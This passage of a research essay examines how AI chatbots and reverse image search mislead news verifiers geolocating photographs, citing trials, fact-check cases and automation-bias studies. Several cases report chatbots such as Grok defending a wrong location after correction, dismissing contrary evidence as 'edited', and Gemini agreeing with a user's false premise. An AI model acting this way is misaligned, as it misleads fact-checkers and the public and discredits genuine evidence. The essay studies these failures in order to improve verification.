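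A verifier can open a reverse image search result and see whether the picture is there, but an AI model may not provide a source they can open. In a 2023 trial that Bellingcat describes in *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?*, Bing's answer cited a similar image, supposedly in a Flickr album, with a pin on a map. The link led to an error page, and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Bing's coordinates were only a few hundred metres off, so the answer would have seemed plausible to someone who knew the area.

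Reverse image search can also mislead when it finds no match. *No Exact Matches Found* (Hunter, 2026), a blog post for an investigation training firm, describes a search for a photograph from Donetsk in eastern Ukraine. Google Lens found no exact matches and suggested that the picture might be unique or not yet widely shared. Google's AI Mode confidently gave the wrong location. The Russian search engine Yandex found the same file in three sizes on several websites. A verifier who stopped at Google Lens could have mistaken an old picture for a new one.

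Videos are even harder to trace with reverse image search. In a test reported in *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), researchers submitted 16 frames from each video to Google Lens and found the source of 26% of the videos. They found up to 60% by repeatedly searching for text about the people, events and places shown. Search engines often index a video's cover image but not its other frames.

### Which results come first

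The best evidence on what reverse image search returns comes from Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification to Amplification*. They took 95 misleading images from American fact-checking sites in 2024 and searched for each one on Google seven times over 15 days. Then they classified the top results by whether they repeated the false claim, debunked it or were irrelevant:

| | Exact matches | Visual matches |
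|---|---|---|
| All results: repeated the false claim | 37.2% | 10.9% |
| All results: debunked it | 27.7% | 7.7% |
| All results: irrelevant | 32.1% | 78.9% |
| First result: repeated the false claim | 37.1% | 16.5% |
| First result: debunked it | 41.7% | 24.5% |

The first result was slightly more likely to debunk the claim than to repeat it, but from the second result down, repetition was more common. Lin and colleagues cite eye-tracking research showing that people concentrate on the top results and mostly stay on the first page, so the order matters. But they audited the search engine and didn't test users, so they can't say how many people would have believed a false caption.

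Reverse image search results were worse on average for real photographs with false captions, which verifiers often have to geolocate, than for AI-generated images, though the difference was statistically significant only for visual matches. Results improved for about a week after a fact-check appeared and then got worse again. Every search took place after a professional had debunked the image, whereas a verifier working on a breaking story searches earlier, when there may be no debunking to find.

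The audit may be too pessimistic because the researchers counted a page as relevant only if it discussed the same issue as the fact-check. An old news article that shows the photograph and gives its true location might therefore count as irrelevant, even though it is what a verifier hopes to find.

Ten pages with the same caption may all have copied it from one post, so they should count as one source. The date of the earliest copy is more useful than the number of copies. A photograph that was online in 2019 can't show an airstrike from this week, even if other pages caption it that way.

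### Searching can strengthen a false belief

The strongest evidence that searching can mislead people comes from experiments with news articles, not pictures. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in the United States. Participants judged whether popular articles were true, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of six professional fact-checkers. In two experiments, one group searched online before judging and another didn't. In the other three, the same people judged an article, searched, and judged it again.

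| Study | Comparison | False articles rated true | True articles rated true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2 | Before and after searching, within 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| 3 | Before and after searching, 3 to 6 months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Before and after searching, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
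| 5 | Separate groups, with Google required | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In the second study, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false or misleading changed their verdict to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false. So a correct first judgement didn't reliably keep people from being misled by what they found. Some may have changed their minds simply because they were asked twice, but the studies with separate groups don't have this problem and found an effect in the same direction.

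Aslett and colleagues suspected that searching could increase belief in false articles because of "data voids", topics where a search returns little except unreliable pages. In their fifth study, a browser extension recorded the top ten Google results. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable news sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. This doesn't prove that the results caused the difference, because people's own search terms affected what they saw.

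The search terms strongly affected whether unreliable sites appeared in the results. When people searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other searches. For an article warning of an "engineered famine", 63% of searches that included "engineered" returned unreliable results, while none of the searches for the famine without that word did.

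A verifier can make the same mistake by searching for the words of a caption. If a video supposedly shows migrants on a beach in Dover, a search for "Dover beach migrants" will tend to find other posts that make the claim. Searching with the picture avoids those words, although Hunter notes that adding keywords still steers the results. Even without keywords, if a cropped copy has circulated only with the false caption, its exact matches may all repeat that caption. An uncropped frame could give better results.

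Searching doesn't always increase belief in misleading content. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 people's average credibility rating for misleading videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after they searched online. They were already sceptical, though, and may have looked for different things than people who weren't sure.

### When people search with the picture

*Closing the Motivation Gap* (Qian, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,421 Americans that came closer to the verifier's task. Participants judged four posts on an imitation social media site. All four had real, unedited photographs, but two had captions about unrelated events. Most participants first saw an infographic about reverse image search, and some were then paid for each search they ran.

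Participants who were paid to run reverse image searches scored 0.25 on a scale from −4 to 4 for telling accurate posts from misleading ones. Those who were taught the method but weren't paid scored −0.04, so they essentially couldn't tell the difference. Searching seems to have helped a little, but 0.25 is still a poor score. Qian and colleagues don't report which results people opened, so it isn't clear whether those who still misjudged posts found nothing useful or believed a false caption.

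*Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking of Out-of-Context Images via Online Resources* (2021) reports a user study in which workers judged whether captions belonged to photographs, using evidence that the researchers had gathered by searching. The workers found other images the most helpful kind of evidence (64%). For some of the pairs they found difficult, the search had missed the photograph and returned only unrelated or inconclusive pictures.

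Published fact-checks can't show how often reverse image searches fail or mislead. *AMMeBa* (2024), a large survey of fact-checks, found that nearly all those that mentioned a reverse image search reported a successful one. Fact-checkers have little reason to write about searches that found nothing, and they can't report false matches they didn't notice.

### Bellingcat's accuracy trials

In June 2025, Bellingcat compared 20 AI models with Google Lens on 25 of its staff's holiday photographs, for a total of 500 tests. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best. According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens, and the rest did worse.

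Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* repeated the trial two months later. Bellingcat had published five of the photographs in the meantime, so it dropped them and used the remaining 20. Google AI Mode came first and was the only model to identify the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, where a Ferris wheel stands behind the dunes. Most older models answered Scheveningen, a Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel on its pier, and GPT-5 Pro answered France. Most of the models hallucinated at some point in the trial.

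These results are now out of date. The newest comparison I found is Hunter's, from September 2026, in which AI Mode gave a confident but wrong answer about Donetsk. That error shows that a tool's place in an old ranking is a poor reason to trust its next answer, though one photograph can't show whether AI Mode has got better or worse since Bellingcat's trial.

The choice of photographs also affects which tool scores higher. Private holiday pictures have few or no copies online, so Google Lens had to rely on similar-looking images. With a widely published press photograph, it could find the original and its caption. Bellingcat also gave its lowest score, 0 out of 10, to models that didn't attempt an answer, although "I can't tell" may be the most useful reply for a verifier.

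Accuracy figures don't show what people do with the answers. Suppose tool A is right about 70% of photographs and its mistakes are easy to spot, so verifiers catch 80% of them. Tool B is right about 90%, but its mistakes are persuasive and verifiers catch only 20%. Verifiers would end up with a wrong location for 6% of photographs with tool A (30% × 0.2) and 8% with tool B (10% × 0.8), so the more accurate tool would do more harm. These numbers are invented, and no trial has measured the catch rates for real tools.

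### Search results and AI answers on one page

Searching for an image and asking a model about it are becoming harder to separate, because a verifier who starts by searching for copies can end up reading a model's answer. When Hunter used Google Lens, it opened on a general results tab, with exact matches and AI Mode on separate tabs. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Images Results With Lens To AI Mode* that the Lens button in Google's image results now also leads to AI follow-up questions.

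The two kinds of error can combine. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes a viral video that supposedly showed asylum seekers arriving in Dover but appears to show a crowd on a beach in Goa, India. The AI summary above the search results placed the scene on Dover Beach, "a pebble beach on the coast of England". Summaries for three other clips also repeated claims that Full Fact had already debunked.

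Google blamed the search results, which included posts that paired the footage with false captions. If so, the summary repeated the posts below it but appeared to confirm them independently. A single fluent answer also hides disagreement between captions. On a page of results, a verifier might see "Dover" in one caption and "Goa" in another and realise that at least one is wrong.

Links don't necessarily solve this. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* describes another case, in which a summary called a fake image a still from a BBC report and linked to a real BBC article about the attack. The article showed that the attack had happened, but not that the image was genuine. The verifier has to open the link and check whether the image appears there.

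Combining web image search with an AI model can work well if bad matches are filtered out. *GeoSearch* (Le-Duc, Nguyen-Son and Dao, 2026) describes a system that gave a model the text of web pages found with Google Lens. The system accepted the resulting location immediately only if the photograph and the web image shared at least 50 matching points and at least half of those fitted the same geometric arrangement. Otherwise, the location had to pass a confidence test. If it failed, the system used a method without web search.

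On one set of photographs, this raised the share located within a kilometre from 10.1% to 23.6%. The photographs came from Flickr, so some of the gain may come from finding the original pages. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that web search didn't reliably improve models' answers when the picture contained little to search for.

### One flood photograph, two routes

The photograph of the 2024 Valencia floods in CJR's test shows how the two methods can correct each other. Google's reverse image search found news articles with the same picture, many crediting Alberto Saiz of the Associated Press. A verifier could open one, compare the pictures and read the agency's caption, which names Valencia and gives the date.

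Perplexity, an AI search service, reached the same answer differently. It picked out a Spanish-looking licence plate, southern European buildings and muddy brown water, then searched for floods that matched. This was the only one of the ten photographs for which Perplexity got the place, date and photographer right. Grok started from similar clues but wrongly chose Venice because of the "Venice Beach" shirt. Checking the agency's caption reveals that mistake within a minute.

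Suppose someone reposts the photograph as a flood in Venice, and the copies rise to the top of the search results. A verifier who reads only the first result gets "Venice", and so does one who asks Grok. The two methods agree for unrelated reasons, and both are wrong. This time, the clues in the picture help expose the false caption. A Spanish plate is unexpected in Venice, so the verifier has a reason to look past the first result for the agency's original.

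Verifiers have a good chance of catching a model's wrong inference by searching for copies of the image, and a wrong caption by checking the details in the picture. Neither check identifies the street, so verifiers who need the exact spot still have to check street-level imagery.

### The missing experiment

I found no study that compares the two kinds of anchoring on the same images. Wazzan and colleagues compared a search engine with a chatbot, but people typed words into both. *COVE* (2025) describes a study that gave some people an AI-written summary of a photograph's context, but the instructions did not allow reverse image searches.

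To test this directly, researchers would ask verifiers to guess where the same photographs were taken. One group would then see a page of reverse image search results, another would see a model's answer, and a third would get no suggestion. All verifiers could check further before giving a final location, and the researchers would record what each verifier opened.

Some suggestions would be deliberately wrong, and both groups would see the same wrong town. For a beach in Goa, the top search result would have a caption placing it in Dover, and the model's answer would name Dover and list plausible clues. Both tools would have to be right equally often, because otherwise people might reasonably trust one more. The researchers would also need to save the search results in advance, since live results change from day to day.

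Even then, the groups could differ because people trust a match more than an inference, or because they are less critical of one answer than of a list. To separate these explanations, researchers could show a fourth group the model's answer as a ranked list of three places, each with its own clues.

If people accepted 30% of the wrong locations suggested by reverse image search and 40% of those suggested by the model, each group in the experiment would need to judge about 350 wrong suggestions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With six wrong suggestions planted per person, that is about 60 people per group, or somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to be alike. Enough students would be easy to recruit, but professional verifiers would be much harder to find.

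## When wrong AI locations entered news verification

Since 2025, fact-checkers have documented several cases in which a chatbot put a news photograph in the wrong country and people repeated its answer. Many of the pictures were authentic and correctly captioned, but people cited the wrong location as a reason to call them fake. Published accounts usually describe how someone established the truth, but rarely what people believed before they asked the chatbot.

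### The graves in Minab

On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*). Two days later, Iran's foreign minister posted an aerial photograph of rows of freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated.

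Chatbots gave people another reason to doubt the photograph. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* records that Gemini and Grok reportedly identified it as disaster imagery from Turkey or Indonesia. In India, a lawyer and influencer replied to a politician who had shared the photograph, "This picture is of Indonesia during Covid". His post got more than 600,000 views, and the next day he wrote the same about another photograph of the site. Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, doesn't say where he got the idea. He may have asked a chatbot, or the chatbots may have picked up the Indonesia claim from posts like his.

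Alt News ran a reverse image search and found the foreign minister's post and a copy of the picture on the Reuters website, dated 2 March. Reuters credited the picture to an Iranian government media department and a regional news agency, so its caption wasn't fully independent of the government making the claim. Alt News therefore compared pictures of the burial site with Google Maps imagery and found that they showed Minab's cemetery. Other researchers confirmed the location with satellite images.

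This ruled out Turkey and Indonesia, but a matching location doesn't prove that a picture is genuine. Staff of the human rights organisation WITNESS warn in the Reuters Institute article *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt* that a realistic fake can copy the features of a real place. The map also couldn't show who the graves were for, which depended on other evidence about the strike and the funerals.

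### A girl in Gaza

On 2 August 2025, Omar Al-Qattaa, a photographer for the news agency AFP, photographed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in her mother's arms in Gaza City. Her mother said Mariam weighed nine kilograms, down from 25 before the war. When people on X asked Grok about the photograph, it answered that it showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old girl, in Yemen in October 2018.

Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament, had posted the picture. According to Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025), which carries AFP's account, unnamed people accused him of spreading disinformation about the war. Internet users had also accused the newspaper *Libération* of manipulation after it published another of Al-Qattaa's photographs. That picture was authentic and taken in July, but Grok had placed it in Yemen in 2016.

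Grok attributed the photograph of Mariam to Tyler Hicks of *The New York Times*, as Brussels Signal's *French MP slams Musk’s AI Grok for ‘spreading fake news’* (2025) reports. Hicks did photograph Amal Hussain in Yemen in 2018, so a person who searched for those names would have found a well-known picture of a starving girl and might have taken this as confirmation. Comparing the two photographs side by side would have shown that they were of different children.

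Asking Grok again didn't reliably help. When Caron gave it the correct source, it replied that its first answer was right and that the source referred to a different photo. It later acknowledged the error, then repeated the Yemen claim the next day. AFP also tried Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. It too placed the picture in Yemen, even though its training had included AFP's articles.

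AFP could settle the matter because its photographer had taken the picture and the girl's mother had spoken to the agency. An outside verifier could have found the photograph in Getty's catalogue, credited to AFP.

### How a wrong place discredits a real picture

Fact-checkers often find old photographs presented as new ones, so "this is really Yemen in 2018" sounds like a normal correction. The claim is only about where and when a real photograph was taken, so a tool that detects AI-generated images can't refute it.

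Specific details can make a wrong answer more convincing, but they can also expose it. In July 2025, Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press photographed a girl pleading for food in Gaza City. Grok said she was a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in August 2014. DW's *Fact check* (2025) quotes one reply that dated the picture to 10 August. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) reports another that gave 11 August and named a Reuters photographer, Rodi Said. The conflicting dates were a sign that Grok's identification might be wrong.

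Dirga checked Said's work and found that he had photographed Yazidi refugees that month, including a girl of about the same age. None of his pictures matched the one from Gaza. AP's records listed the Gaza picture among others from the same day, including one of the same girl from another angle.

A chatbot doesn't always change its answer when evidence in the picture contradicts it. In March 2026, a genuine video showed fire running along drainage canals beside a road in Tehran. Grok identified it as a 2017 wildfire beside a Los Angeles freeway. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that users gave Grok footage of the 2017 fire for comparison and X's head of product told it to revise its answer. Grok still gave Los Angeles as the location and described the Persian road signs, probably the best evidence against its answer, as "edited".

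Grok attributed another real video from Tehran to Italy because of what it called Italian flags. Iran's flag has the same three colours, which may explain the mistake. A verifier could have zoomed in to check whether the stripes were vertical, as on Italy's flag, or horizontal, as on Iran's.

DW found that many people used Grok's claims about the Gaza pictures to argue that hunger there was less severe than reported. Alimardani and Rigot describe a broader version of this tactic, the "liar's dividend", in which people exploit the existence of convincing fakes to dismiss real evidence. They argue that a false accusation only needs to create doubt for a while, because disbelief has already spread by the time someone disproves it.

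### Wrong locations that support a false caption

The opposite mistake is also common. Full Fact's 2026 trial includes several cases in which chatbots put a video or image in the wrong place:

| What it showed | The chatbot's answer | Chatbots that made the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A gas explosion in Russia | A large fire in Belfast | Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| A religious procession in Poland | A protest in Southampton | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
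| A traffic jam in Armenia | People trying to leave Crimea | Grok |
| The same traffic jam | The Burning Man festival in Nevada | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Spanish football fans | A protest in Albania | Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| A fire in Saudi Arabia | A fire in Tel Aviv | Grok |

Many of these answers repeated the false caption that Full Fact was checking, as Google Lens's summary did with the beach in Goa. The two answers about Armenia are more informative because they can't both have come from the same caption. At least one chatbot must have got the location it gave from somewhere else.

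The trial can't show whether chatbots more often accept false claims about pictures or reject true ones. Full Fact asked about claims it was about to debunk, so it had few chances to see a chatbot reject an authentic, correctly captioned picture. It found that Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real. Grok and a Gemini model had also rejected the real photograph of the graves in Minab, so a general tendency to believe or disbelieve pictures doesn't explain the errors.

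Some chatbots gave correct answers after Full Fact published its articles, and several of these answers cited the articles. If a chatbot gives the same location that a newsroom has already published, it may be drawing on the newsroom's article, so its answer shouldn't count as a second source.

### Kabul or Los Angeles

In June 2025, President Trump sent National Guard troops to Los Angeles during protests over immigration raids. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted two photographs of troops sleeping on a floor. An X user whose profile described her as an "OSINT (open-source intelligence) journalist" posted a ChatGPT answer that dated the pictures to the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. Her post got 214,300 views in two days. Dirks (2025), who traced the claim for the media-rating company NewsGuard, found that it appeared to have started with her post.

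Critics of Newsom repeated the claim and accused him of using old pictures. Grok also linked the photographs to Afghanistan.

ChatGPT had given a date and named an American military image archive, so its answer was easy to test. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025) describes a search of that archive for everything labelled "Afghanistan Evacuation" and published on that date. The search returned 78 images, which included neither photograph. Reverse image searches found no copies from before 9 June 2025, when the *San Francisco Chronicle* published both.

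These checks gave the fact-checkers strong enough evidence to reject Kabul, the AI's location, but didn't show exactly where the pictures were taken. The *Chronicle* got the pictures from an unnamed source involved in the deployment and could say only that they appeared to show basements or loading docks in federal buildings. A bare floor covered with sleeping soldiers gives a verifier few details to match with a known place, so the case for Los Angeles depended mainly on the newspaper's source.

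*How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* (Tuquero, 2025) describes an early reply to Newsom, probably from the same user, who asked why the pictures were so grainy and attached the Kabul answer. She later wrote that she had used ChatGPT and reverse image search, had seen the pictures in the *Chronicle*, and now accepted that they weren't from Afghanistan.

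This is close to an error of commission by an investigator, but a profile description doesn't show that she worked as a journalist, and her question suggests that she already distrusted the pictures. ChatGPT may have led her to place them in Kabul, or it may have given her a specific reason for a doubt she already had. A note of her first guess would have helped distinguish these explanations.

### The work of rebutting an answer

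No one seems to have measured how much time verifiers lose to wrong AI locations, but the cases show duplicated work. NewsGuard, Lead Stories and PolitiFact, which published Tuquero's article, each investigated the troop photographs. PolitiFact searched the same military archive as Lead Stories, using different terms. DW and the Australian agency AAP, where Dirga works, both traced Hana's photograph from Gaza.

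Sometimes whoever posted the footage has to verify it. In September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police published a video of a crowd at a rally on Whitehall. When a user asked Grok when and where it was from, Grok wrongly placed it in Trafalgar Square during a 2020 protest. The question was neutral, so its wording can't explain the mistake.

The police replied with a labelled comparison showing the junction of Whitehall and Horse Guards Avenue. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025) confirmed the location from a statue of the 8th Duke of Devonshire behind the police line. Trafalgar Square is about five minutes' walk away, so a viewer who vaguely recognised central London would have found that answer much more plausible than Yemen or Kabul.

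Establishing a location can take hours even with a chatbot's help. Full Fact's *From London to Java* (2025) describes a video of women in niqabs (veils that leave only the eyes uncovered) with a caption placing them in London. A reverse image search led to a TikTok post tagged with an Islamic boarding school in Temboro, on the Indonesian island of Java. The fact-checkers then found a compilation of similar clips, gave ChatGPT stills from it and the possible location, and asked for coordinates.

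The coordinates led to a genuine Street View match, but for a different clip, filmed outside the school's dormitories. The fact-checkers noticed that the original video didn't fit there or anywhere nearby. ChatGPT and other models couldn't place it, so the fact-checkers went back to the picture, which showed a wall with an angled entrance, a row of trees and what seemed to be a fairly straight street. Better copies also showed green lintels on a building behind. They compared these features with satellite images, found the street on the east side of the school campus and confirmed it in Street View.

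The dormitory match alone would have made London look very unlikely, since the clips seemed to come from the same area. The fact-checkers could easily have stopped there and published the wrong street. They avoided this by comparing the location with the exact clip they were checking. The whole search took hours, according to the article, which doesn't specify how much time ChatGPT saved or added.

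### Why the cases can't measure automation bias

Most people misled in these cases were members of the public with no professional duty to check, and some probably wanted the picture to be false. Without the chatbot, they might have dismissed it for another reason, as the accounts that called the Minab photograph AI-generated did.

The published cases also overrepresent Grok. It appears in nearly all of them, partly because it replies in public on X, where fact-checkers can find its mistakes. ChatGPT's mistakes usually stay private unless someone posts a screenshot.

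A screenshot of a Grok reply shows only one of many. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) collected 312 replies from Grok about one AI-generated video of a destroyed airport. Some replies posted within the same minute contradicted each other. Before users added a correction to the post, 31% of the replies accepted that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and a further 3% accepted the damage as real but named another airport. Anyone could have picked the reply that supported their view. Grok also dated the Metropolitan Police video correctly many times, but the wrong answers still spread.

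The screenshot may not show the question either. When WITNESS staff asked Gemini neutrally about a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv, it identified the scene correctly. When they said they had read that the photograph was from the Los Angeles fires and asked Gemini to confirm this, it agreed.

Verifiers rarely write about the suggestions that helped them or the ones they rejected. Full Fact's account of the Java video is unusual because it includes a suggestion that was only partly useful.

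It is harder still to find professionals who were misled. A brief search found no newsroom corrections in which an outlet admitted to publishing a wrong location from an AI model. The search didn't cover police or human rights inquiries, so it is weak evidence that such cases are rare. News organisations do disclose other AI mistakes. Press Gazette reports that the Australian site Crikey removed an article in March 2026 because its author had used AI against the site's rules. But an outlet correcting a location would usually say only that the photograph was taken somewhere else, so readers wouldn't know that the error came from a chatbot.

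## Whether experience and a second reviewer protect against the error

Professionals rarely publish accounts of being misled by an AI-proposed location, but several have described how they use AI and check its answers. Foeke Postma, an investigator at Bellingcat, told CJR that models sometimes pick out signs, plants, building styles or landscapes that he might not recognise at once. Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, called a model's reasoning "very often just a first draft", valuable if it supplies a place or a clue that someone can then verify. Willison (2025) quotes Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, comparing the newer models to an electric whisk, which does the same job faster than a hand whisk but still requires the cook to check the result.

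Caulfield also warned that people without some expertise can't tell when a model is doing well and when it is inventing things. A newcomer may not know that banana plants grow in most of the tropics, or that a shirt is poor evidence of a location. But someone who knows this may still not open the satellite imagery, and Dekens's essay was about working analysts who had stopped doing so.

These remarks show how some people use AI suggestions carefully. They can't show how often careful users accept a wrong location, because a verifier who misses an error doesn't know to report it. The speakers are also unusually skilled, and their habits may not be typical of a newsroom. Without experiments on verifiers, the best evidence comes from other professions in which people check a machine's suggestions.

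### Choosing from a computer's candidates

In an experiment published in 2012, researchers gave 23 fingerprint examiners a total of 3,680 lists of possible matches from a computer search during their normal casework. Each list had 15 prints, and the researchers varied the position of the true match.

The true match's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or called the comparison inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to declare a false match with a print near the top of the list, and they made this error even when the true match was further down.

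A verifier gets a similar list from a reverse image search, or from a model that suggests its three most likely towns. If the first candidate looks like a good match, the verifier could stop before checking the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the examiners had every candidate print in front of them, whereas a verifier has to find imagery of each town. Chatbots also often name only one place, so there is no list to check.

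In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues asked participants to find a passport applicant in a list of eight similar faces. Commercial software had chosen the faces from a database of more than a million Australian passport photographs. The right person appeared in half of the lists, and participants had 18 seconds for each list.

| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
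|---|---|---|
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Ordinary passport staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

The ordinary staff had worked at the passport office for an average of 8.2 years and used the software every day, but they did no better than untrained people. Years of service had no detectable relationship with accuracy in either professional group. In White and Kemp (2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them, without any software. They accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs, and the more experienced officers were again no more accurate.

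The specialists' results are more encouraging, though there were only seven of them. They may have improved through training, feedback and discussion with colleagues, or they may have been better at the task from the start. They picked the wrong face less often than the other groups, but when the right face was there, they were just as likely to say it wasn't.

White and colleagues suspect that searching such a large database made the task harder, because the software could find very convincing lookalikes. A model that has learned from pictures of thousands of towns probably also tends to suggest wrong places that resemble the photograph, so a verifier who checks only for a general resemblance will often find one.

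### A verdict attached to the picture

The passport software listed candidates without marking which was right. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested how seeing a verdict first affects people's judgments. Their 376 participants were paid volunteers, not professionals. Each judged 12 pairs of faces, and most saw every pair labelled "same person" or "different people". Some of these volunteers were told the labels came from a computer, and others that they came from a person. About half saw a given pair labelled "same person" and the rest saw it labelled "different people", so the labels gave no information about the right answer.

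Volunteers wrongly matched the faces of two different people 25% of the time when the label read "same", 17% when it read "different", and 19% when there was no label. The labels changed how much similarity people required before answering "same", but had no clear effect on how well they could tell the faces apart. In geolocation, a verifier who has read the suggestion "Beirut" might see the same rooflines as anyone else but accept a looser match.

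Before starting, volunteers were asked whether they trusted either other people or computers to identify someone. Of those asked about people, 18% said they didn't, compared with 8% of those asked about computers. Yet both sources swayed the volunteers equally. Their stated distrust didn't protect them, which is another reason to be careful with self-reports. A colleague's proposed location could therefore influence a second reviewer as much as a model's could.

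Human oversight can make a good system's results worse. Carragher and Hancock (2022) gave people advice from a simulated face recognition system. People did better with the advice than without it, but worse than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its mistakes, even when it was wrong only about pairs of faces that people usually find easy.

### Journalists with a deepfake detector

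The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024) describes the study closest to newsroom work, a role-play exercise. Saniat Sohrawardi and colleagues gave 24 American journalists breaking-news scenarios modelled on the game Dungeons & Dragons. The journalists decided how to verify videos and whether to publish, and could use DeFake, a deepfake detector the researchers had built for journalists.

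The journalists generally started with traditional methods, such as contacting established sources, and turned to the detector when they ran into obstacles such as a lack of time. They were more thorough when a video could have a large social or political impact. A few relied too much on the detector, especially when its result matched their first impression.

This supports the practitioners' claim that professionals can treat AI as one tool among several. The exercise also included decisions that most experiments leave out, such as whether to call someone or hold the story. But "a few" out of 24 doesn't give a usable error rate, and the journalists were judging whether a video was manipulated, not where someone filmed it. A detector's result is also harder to check by eye than a proposed street, which a verifier can compare with street-level imagery.

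The finding about first impressions suggests that writing down a guess before consulting a model may not fully protect against the error. If a verifier guesses Lebanon and the model then answers "Beirut", the agreement may seem like stronger confirmation than it is.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied experience with AI, as distinct from experience with the task, among 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

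People with the least AI background changed their answers after about 20% of the AI's recommendations. The figure peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people more willing to follow it than none at all. But the measure counts every change of answer, including corrections, so it isn't a rate of automation bias.

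Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier sample who had all attended university. In the easier rounds, where the features needed to check the answer were at least partly visible, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

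Those percentages make the errors look rarer than they were, because they appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. In an analysis of only the rounds with wrong AI advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would suggest far too little trust in the AI. The figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, so a cadet who was already right and kept that answer would count as having "rejected" the AI. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). The analysis covers 516, nearly all of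 them.

The cadets did consider the AI's supposed quality. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser, whether AI or human, was described as extensively tested, and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The public barely distinguished between the two. For a newsroom, the equivalent would be trusting a model more on the kinds of photographs where it has a good record.

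Military education may not explain the difference. The public sample took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used AI. The cadets also scored 77% in the practice rounds, against 52% for the public, although adjusting for those scores didn't remove the difference. The cadets were also students rather than working officers.

The task resembles geolocation in that people compared visible features with a reference and then saw a suggestion. But they had only two possible answers and were given the reference. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, and participants didn't have to decide whether to keep searching.

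### When the model is almost always right

As models improve, they will suggest fewer wrong locations, and verifiers may become worse at catching those that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The students in Skitka's study followed most of the wrong instructions from a usually reliable aid, which fits this pattern.

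Rare errors are harder to catch, even without a machine's advice. White and colleagues cite laboratory studies of photo-ID checks in which people detected mismatches less well when only 10% of the cards were false. Real fraud can be much rarer, at about one passport application in 400 by one estimate. The specialists' 69.1% accuracy came from a test in which half the lists contained a match, so it may overstate their accuracy at work.

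Mueller (2024) reports in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* that automated face recognition helps people spot infrequent face mismatches but can also bias them. An AI that places a video far from its captioned town could similarly alert a verifier who has checked 50 accurate captions in a row.

Personal experience is a poor guide to rare errors. If a model is wrong on average once in 50 answers, there is about a 36% chance that the first 50 answers a verifier gets will all be right. Even after 200 answers, the verifier can expect to have seen only four mistakes, and may not have noticed all of them.

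The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Howard and colleagues point out that the same features can mislead both people and face recognition systems. In geolocation, a better model might no longer confuse Myanmar with Moscow but still confuse two neighbouring towns with identical street furniture, which a verifier also struggles to tell apart.

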